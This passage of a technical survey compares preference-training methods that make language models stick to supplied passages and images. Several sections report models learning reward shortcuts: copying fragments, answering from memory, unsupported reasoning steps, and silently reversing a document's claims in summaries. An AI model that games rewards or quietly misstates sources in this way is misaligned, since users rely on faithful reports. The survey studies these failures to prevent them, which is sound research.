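Their own method, SymMPO, exchanges the evidence in a way that keeps the derivation intact. It pairs each image with the most similar one in the collection and obtains a good answer for each. Answer $y$ is the positive for image $v$ and the negative for image $v'$, while $y'$ is the reverse. With $r(v,y)$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of answer $y$ given image $v$ (the question is the same throughout), the main loss is

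$$
-\log\sigma\big(r(v,y)-r(v,y')\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(r(v',y')-r(v',y)\big).
$$

Each comparison now has a single input, so the $Z$ terms cancel. The exchange also penalizes shortcuts. Suppose only $y$ has the opening phrase, and the model learns to prefer it by the same margin of 2 as in the earlier example. The first part of the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, but the second rises from 0.693 to 2.127, because $y$ is the wrong answer there. The total rises from 1.386 to 2.254, so training will push the model away from the shortcut.

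Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model with all three methods on the same data.

| Measure | Before training | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with absent objects (lower is better) | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| MMHalBench score | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| MMHalBench responses with hallucinations (lower is better) | 56.2% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
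| Correct answers about objects, attributes and relations | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |

SymMPO beats mDPO on all four measures. Ordinary DPO is clearly best on the first, which measures mentions of absent objects. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the captions behind their training pairs lacked fine visual detail. The model trained with DPO may also describe fewer objects, which would reduce this error without better use of the image. DPO brought no improvement on direct questions, where saying less doesn't help. Removing the exchange from SymMPO raised the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 42.7% to 50.0%, though descriptions with absent objects became slightly rarer.

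Two papers extend mDPO's idea. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) contrasts the right image with several wrong ones. *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write image descriptions for web pages, contrasts the surrounding text as well as the image and the answer.

The work closest to the problem of passages is by Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*. They give a model an image together with a helpful caption and measure how much the caption strengthens its preference for the correct answer. Their measure, contextual preference gain, is

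$$
\text{CPG} = \big[r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big] - \big[r(x',y^+) - r(x',y^-)\big],
$$

where $x$ is the full input and $x'$ is the same input without the caption. If the model prefers the positive by 2 with the caption and by 2 without it, the gain is 0. Ko and colleagues found gains close to zero after training with DPO and two variants, one of which corrects for length. Models with higher gains hallucinated less.

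A low gain is not always a fault, because the image stays in the input and may already show everything in the caption. But rewarding a higher gain reduced the share of a small Qwen model's descriptions that mentioned absent objects from 2.5% to 1.6%.

Their method needs two additions to the DPO loss. The first rewards a larger gain. The second applies DPO to the input without the caption, which stops the model from increasing the gain merely by losing its preference on that input. With only the first addition, the Qwen model got worse, at 3.5%. The second doesn't carry over well to passages, because the image still shows which answer is right without the caption, but without the passages there may be no evidence at all. Training the model to prefer the supported answer when it has no evidence would teach it to memorize that answer.

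Preference training can also teach a model to favor one kind of input over another. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) applied DPO to a Qwen model using 1,834 pairs based on NQ-Swap, with the misleading passages presented as images. Before training, the model mostly followed whichever came last, text or image. Afterwards it followed misleading images less often overall, but when the text came last it favored text even more strongly than before, so the training had reduced its reliance on images without making it better at weighing the two.

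### Checks for shortcuts

The simplest check is to train a small classifier to tell positives from negatives using only the questions and answers, without the evidence. It is tested on pairs it hasn't seen, with both answers of a pair kept on the same side of the split. If the pairs differ only in support, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 200 test pairs the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would already be suspicious. Running the test with length alone, then with the opening words and then with the full text helps locate the cause.

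A high score shows that a shortcut is available, but the model may not have learned it. The classifier may also encode facts about the world, which would let it separate true answers from false ones. A weak classifier can miss a shortcut that a large model would find.

Differences in length are easy to correct, either by keeping only pairs whose answers have similar lengths or by balancing the data so that the negative is longer in half of the pairs. Balancing discards fewer pairs, but the balance should hold among both short and long answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts outputs into four groups by length and scores hallucination detectors within each group, so that a detector can't succeed merely by flagging long outputs. Grouping a trained model's answers in the same way would show whether they have become more faithful or only shorter.

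Swapping the passages so that the label flips is a stronger remedy. For the iPhone question, two passages could both give the release date, with one also mentioning the 3.5-inch screen and the other the 2-megapixel camera. Each answer would give the date and one of these details. The answer about the screen is the positive with the first passage and the negative with the second. Both answers are true and about equally long, and each is the positive exactly half the time, so no rule based on the answer alone can do better than chance. Training on these pairs also penalizes adding true details that the passage doesn't support.

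The exchange can also be used to test a trained model, by measuring its preference between the two answers with each passage in turn. A model that relies on support will reverse its preference, while one that relies on a shortcut will keep it. This works better than removing the passages, because a model could learn to begin with "Based on the passages" only when it has some, and would then seem to be using their content.

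The last method is to edit only the unsupported claim. *Groc-PO* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing collection of such edits, RLHF-V, in which people corrected the errors in models' image descriptions. The corrected description is the positive and the original is the negative, so the two are similar in style and the negative contains errors that a model really made.

Results with these pairs vary. Liu and colleagues report that training on 1,400 of them reduced the share of one model's descriptions that mentioned absent objects from 53.0% to 8.5%. According to Zheng and colleagues, training on RLHF-V lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate from 36.4% to 26.3% on one test but only from 61.4% to 60.4% on another. Negatives made by small edits to faithful answers aren't always useful either. Huang and colleagues gained little from negatives that only swapped names.

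Editing can also bring back the length problem, because if the editor always deletes the unsupported claim, the positive will be shorter every time. It is better to replace the claim with a supported one of similar length, for example by changing "with a 3.5-inch screen" to "in the United States". The editor's wording may still be recognizable, so the edited pairs should also go through the classifier with the evidence hidden.

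## What penalising answers from memory teaches the model

DPO widens the gap between two answers' probabilities, but the size of the gap doesn't determine what the model will write in place of the rejected answer. When an answer from memory becomes less likely, the probability it loses may go to a better answer or to unwanted text.

### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training in which the loss falls steadily while the positive answer becomes less likely. This happens in SSFO, where Tang and colleagues found that answers written with the passage and answers written without it both lost probability during training.

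A drop in the probability of the positive answer can be harmless. A thirty-word answer can be phrased in very many ways, and the model may just be moving to another phrasing. But *Unintentional Unalignment* also found cases it calls catastrophic, in which the probability moved to answers that meant the opposite of the positive one. This happened even when the model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

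Tang and colleagues argue that in SSFO the probability goes to words from the passage. Their argument starts from a formula in *Unintentional Unalignment*. A language model has a fixed vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and it scores $z$ as the next token by the inner product of $W_z$ with its internal state at that point. Suppose the positive continues with one token and the negative with another, and let $V = W_{+} - W_{-}$ be the difference of their vectors. A small DPO update moves the internal state in the direction $V$, so the log-probability of any token $z$ changes at a rate proportional to

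$$
\langle W_z, V\rangle \;-\; \sum_{v} p(v)\,\langle W_v, V\rangle .
$$

Tang and colleagues write only the first term. The second term is the same for every token and keeps the probabilities summing to one. A token therefore gains probability if its vector is much more similar to that of the token in the positive answer than to that of the token in the negative answer. They expect this to happen for words from the passage, but not for words from memory or irrelevant words.

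Even the positive answer can lose probability, because it mixes material from the passage and from memory. In an invented example where the first coordinate of each vector stands for the passage and the second for memory, the positive answer is $(1,1)$ and the negative is $(0,2)$, so $V = (1,1) - (0,2) = (1,-1)$.

| Next word | Vector | Inner product with $V$ | Probability | Change in log-probability |
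|---|---|---|---|---|
| The positive's, a mixture | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| The negative's, from memory | (0, 2) | −2 | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| A word purely from the passage | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.4 | +1.4 |

Both answers lose, the gap between them widens by 2, and the word from the passage gains. Tang and colleagues hope for this outcome, but it depends on the vectors. A meaningless word with the vector (1, −2) would gain even more.

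The argument also assumes that the words a model recalls differ from those in the passage, which may not be true when the passage happens to support the negative answer. If both answers continue with "2007", $V$ is zero and the probabilities don't change. If they use near-synonyms, $V$ reflects only the difference in wording. *Unintentional Unalignment* found that when the two answers were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the positive answer. The supported negatives that a filter misses may therefore be the most likely to shift probability toward harmful tokens.

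A more basic problem is that $W_z$ is the same for every passage. "Ferraro" has the same vector whether or not the passage supports it as the answer. Making words like "microfiber" more likely in a pair about cleaning screens doesn't explain why the trained model later prefers "Ferraro" to "Molly Ringwald". To produce that preference, training has to change how the model computes its internal state from the passage, which the argument doesn't cover.

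Tang and colleagues support this claim with a measurement on the altered proverbs of MemoTrap. For each proverb, they compared the probabilities of the required word and the familiar word before and after training. On average, the required words became more probable and the familiar ones less probable, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. Some negative correlation is inevitable because probabilities sum to one, and it would be −1 if the two words held all the probability. The probabilities of other words hardly changed, which is more informative because it rules out a large shift to nonsense on this test. But MemoTrap has no passages, and the required word comes from an instruction, so the result shows a shift from a memorized phrase to the prompt, and only indirectly a shift to evidence.

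### A heavier penalty on the negative

If the shift is beneficial, one might encourage it. The variant SSFO-λ multiplies the negative's term in the DPO loss by a constant $\lambda > 1$, so that the number inside the loss becomes

$$
m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].
$$

Suppose both log-probabilities fall by 1. In ordinary DPO the bracket stays at 0. With $\lambda = 1.5$ it becomes $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$, so the loss rewards the model for making both answers less likely.

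Tang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 1.5 in steps. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.8% on NQ-Swap and from 74.8% to 76.5% on MemoTrap. Llama followed detailed instructions slightly less well, scoring 2.50 on FollowBench compared with 2.70 under ordinary SSFO.

The heavier penalty also makes pairs of identical answers harmful. In ordinary DPO, their terms cancel. With $\lambda = 1.5$, half of the negative's term remains, so training lowers the probability of an answer that the passage supports. Filtering should therefore matter more for this variant than for plain SSFO.

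Other papers report problems with such shifts. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both positives and negatives lose probability on test data too, and warns that this can harm generalization. Tang and colleagues cite it for the finding that encouraging the shift can make a model produce unreadable text. SCOPE's models likewise began to repeat themselves when the negatives were too similar to the models' own writing. These findings may be compatible with SSFO's success, because SSFO makes only about a hundred small updates. Its tests also mostly use short answers scored by matching, so they would barely detect a mild decline in the quality of longer text.

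### Blind acceptance of the passages

None of SSFO's pairs contain a passage that the model should doubt, so a model could fit all of them by accepting any passage it is given. This is a problem when the passages are wrong.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulRAG* that existing methods for faithfulness suppress a model's memory, which leaves it unable to evaluate retrieved claims critically. To test this, they used versions of MuSiQue and SQuAD in which the passages contradict what models know. They sorted the errors into over-confidence errors, where the model keeps its answer from memory, and incorrect-match errors, where it gives up that answer but takes the wrong one from the passage.

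| Test | Method | Over-confidence errors | Incorrect-match errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Ordinary prompt | 13.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| | Prompt for faithfulness | 9.0% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| | Decoding for faithfulness | 7.3% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| SQuAD | Ordinary prompt | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| | Prompt for faithfulness | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| | Decoding for faithfulness | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

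On average, the methods reduced over-confidence errors by 6.4 percentage points and increased incorrect matches by 6.7 points. (The paper's introduction swaps these two averages.) The decoding method made the total worse on both tests.

This is good evidence that suppressing memory does harm, but the added errors are misreadings rather than blind acceptance. The tests count the altered passage's answer as correct, so a model that accepted the whole passage and understood it perfectly would make no errors. Suppressing memory may make it harder for a model to find the relevant part of a passage. Zhang and colleagues studied prompts and decoding methods, not training, so their results only suggest what DPO might do. Their own method has the model write down what it knows, look for the parts of the passage about those facts, and reason about any differences. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy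 on SQuAD from 69.5% to 86.3%, so a model can use its memory and still follow the passage.

The usual reply to the objection is that the task requires following the supplied text. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) distinguish requests to report a source from requests for advice. A summary of a controversial document should state the document's claims as written, and a program that extracts clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reported, even if they seem medically odd. But when someone asks whether to drink bleach, the model should not defer to a document that recommends it.

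The reply is convincing for summaries and records but weaker for search, where someone who asks when the iPhone came out wants the true date. An answer such as "The passage gives 2008, but the phone came out in 2007" would serve both kinds of user. But the second half of that answer comes from memory, so training that penalises any claim the passage doesn't support may discourage it.

A prompting experiment shows that this risk is real. Zahraei and colleagues still count a faithful summary as faithful if it comes with a separate disclaimer. When they told models to report the source without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment, Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness on one group of sensitive claims fell by 26.3 percentage points. Much of its faithfulness had depended on disclaimers, which the instruction forbade.

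### Passages that lack the answer

Three studies from 2026 vary the documents to examine how training affects a model's use of evidence. None of them used negative answers written without evidence for training, so they provide only indirect evidence about SSFO and related methods.

Of these papers, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative about abstaining. Its benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 examples, each pairing a question with two passages that differ mainly in whether they contain the answer. For example, one passage dates the start of compulsory education in Massachusetts to 1852, and the other mentions compulsory education without the place or the year. A faithful model should answer when given the first passage and say "I don't know" when given the second.

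Of the 39 models tested (counting a model's reasoning mode separately), 35 answered without evidence far more often than they declined to answer with it. Qwen3.5-27B answered 30.4% of the questions with insufficient passages and declined 5.6% of those with sufficient ones. With its reasoning mode on, the figures were 53.5% and 3.4%. Some of the answers given without evidence were correct, which suggests they came from memory. In most model families, larger models gave more of them.

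Zhang and colleagues then trained models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favors answers that score above the average for their question. When the passage was insufficient, the model scored 1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When the passage was sufficient, it scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did on single-step questions after training with different proportions of sufficient passages. The last column is the share of questions for which it both answered correctly with the sufficient passage and abstained with the insufficient one.

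| Training examples with sufficient passages | Answered without evidence | Abstained despite evidence | Right with both passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 9.6% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A model trained only to answer will answer almost any question. This is a risk for SSFO, which makes no special provision for passages that lack the answer, but the effect should be less extreme than in the last row. The reward in that experiment punished every abstention, whereas SSFO discards the pairs in which "I don't know" would be the negative. Tang and colleagues don't report how often their trained models abstain.

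Balancing sufficient and insufficient passages isn't enough if they come with different kinds of question. Another experiment gave Llama sufficient passages only with multi-step questions and insufficient passages only with single-step questions, or the reverse.

| Training | Several steps: answered without evidence | Several steps: abstained despite evidence | Single step: answered without evidence | Single step: abstained despite evidence |
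|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Sufficient passages only for several steps | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Sufficient passages only for a single step | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both passages for each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

In the second and third rows, the model apparently learned to recognize the type of question and largely ignored whether the passage answered it. Pairing the same question with both passages removes this shortcut.

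The same design would work for negatives written from memory. When the release date is deleted from the iPhone passage, "The passage does not give a release date" is the preferred answer and "June 29, 2007" is a proper negative. With the full passage, "June 29, 2007" is the preferred answer and the other is the negative, so a correct answer from memory is useful in both pairs.

### Documents that change

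In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that a model can become more accurate while relying less on its documents. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns to match a larger model's next-token probabilities at every step. The questions came from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. For each test question, they altered the fact in the paper that determined the answer, updated the other passages that mentioned it, and left the rest alone. They use "evidence bypass" for cases where a model answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer from the altered one.

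The student model was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, altered paper | Evidence bypass | Abstained when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning with correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
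| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% |

In the first four rows, every gain on the original papers comes with a loss on the altered ones. Someone who tested only on the originals would have chosen the model that used the papers least. On PeerQA, a second set of questions about papers, distillation raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on the originals and lowered it by 2.6 on the altered versions.

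Distillation added more bypass when the untrained model, answering without the paper, had a stronger preference for the original answer. The increase was about 5 points where that preference was weak and about 20 points where it was strongest.

This result shows a gap in training on answers from memory. The model's strongest preferences are for answers it would also write without the document. In these cases the original document supports the answer, so it is an accidentally supported negative, and a good filter removes it. Filtering avoids penalising the model for a supported answer, but it also leaves these preferences unchanged. They are the ones most likely to make the model override a document that supports a different answer.

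The last row of the table shows one remedy. Xu and colleagues trained on two versions of each paper and added a loss that requires the answer for the version the model is given to score higher than the answer for the other version. This recovered 66% of the accuracy lost on altered papers and kept 85% of the gain on the originals.

### Ordinary preference training

Zahraei and colleagues studied the general training that turns a language model into an assistant. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in whether the central claim agrees with what models believe, and had models summarize them. They measured the faithfulness gap, which is the share of summaries that are faithful when the claim agrees with those beliefs minus the share when it doesn't.

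The gap grew most during DPO. It rose from 6.3 percentage points after fine-tuning to 26.1 after DPO for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, and from 4.2 to 31.2 for the 70-billion-parameter version. On sensitive topics, the larger model reversed the document's claim without saying so in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data treat faithful summaries of objectionable documents as answers to avoid. To test this, they rebuilt the pairs with such summaries as the positives and repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This shows that the choice of pairs matters a great deal, though they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't separate DPO as an algorithm from the data it trains on.

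It has little bearing on whether withholding the evidence is a good way to write negative answers. It does suggest being careful about the order of training, because a general preference stage after faithfulness training might partly undo that training.

### Scoring the model's own fresh answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model without stored negatives. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, by Si, Zhao and colleagues, describes CANOE, a method in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a set of rules scores them. The model trains on 10,000 questions with passages that GPT-4o wrote around facts from Wikidata. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps of inference, some are mixed with irrelevant ones, and some contradict well-known facts.

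For each question, the model writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences, and a short answer of a few words. It can earn three points.

- The short answer earns a point if it matches the reference exactly.
- The long answer earns a point if the model, given that answer in place of the passage, can produce the correct short answer from it.
- The output earns a point if it has the required format.

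CANOE uses a version of GRPO, which turns the total reward $r_i$ of each answer in a group into an advantage,

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},
$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the passage gives the altered date June 29, 2008, and the model writes four answers. Two give that date and earn 3 points. The other two give 2007 from memory and earn only the point for format. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The answers from memory act as negatives, but the model wrote them with the passage in its input, so they are errors that it currently makes.

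If the passage gives the true date and all four answers agree with it, every advantage is zero and the answers don't change the model. An answer recalled from memory can't become a mislabeled negative here, because the reward depends on the answer, not on how the model produced it.

That advantage is also a weakness, because a correct answer from memory gets the same reward as one taken from the passage. If all the passages were true, the model could get full reward without using them. CANOE's altered passages prevent this. When Si and colleagues replaced them with ordinary ones, average accuracy on short answers fell from 73.1% to 67.8%.

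CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's average score on eleven tasks from 57.4% to 73.6%. Fine-tuning on the same questions gave 56.4%, Context-DPO 59.8%, and SCOPE, trained on news summaries, 63.3%. Context-DPO and SCOPE used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh answers. The CANOE-trained model also kept its accuracy on common facts when it had no passage, so a model can learn to favor a passage over its memory without losing that memory.

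The model can also learn shortcuts from rewards. With ordinary GRPO and a reward only for short answers, it learned to copy fragments, and in one case its entire summary of an article was "Comedy clubs." The reward for long answers prevents this, but it doesn't penalize unsupported additions. For example, "The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007, with a 3.5-inch screen" would earn the point because it leads to the correct date, even though the screen size is unsupported.

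Unsupported reasoning can also go unpunished. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on news articles. They judged 67.4% of its answers faithful, but only 6.0% of its chains of reasoning were free of unsupported sentences. Rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces any faulty steps before it.

The FaithRL method runs the support checker HHEM-2.1 on each sentence of the reasoning. It cuts the text at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there. The original and new continuations enter the same group, which in effect creates a new pair with a shared beginning. Averaged over five sets of questions, ordinary GRPO raised the share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 77.3% but lowered the accuracy score from 44.9 to 38.7. FaithRL raised the share of faithful answers to 79.8% and the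 accuracy score to 62.3.

Reinforcement learning removes the need to store negative answers, but it still needs a way to decide which answers to reward. CANOE needs questions with short, known answers, and Nie and colleagues rely on a support checker, whose mistakes affect the reward. In both methods, the model must also write a group of answers to each question during training, while SSFO needs only two per question, written once before training.
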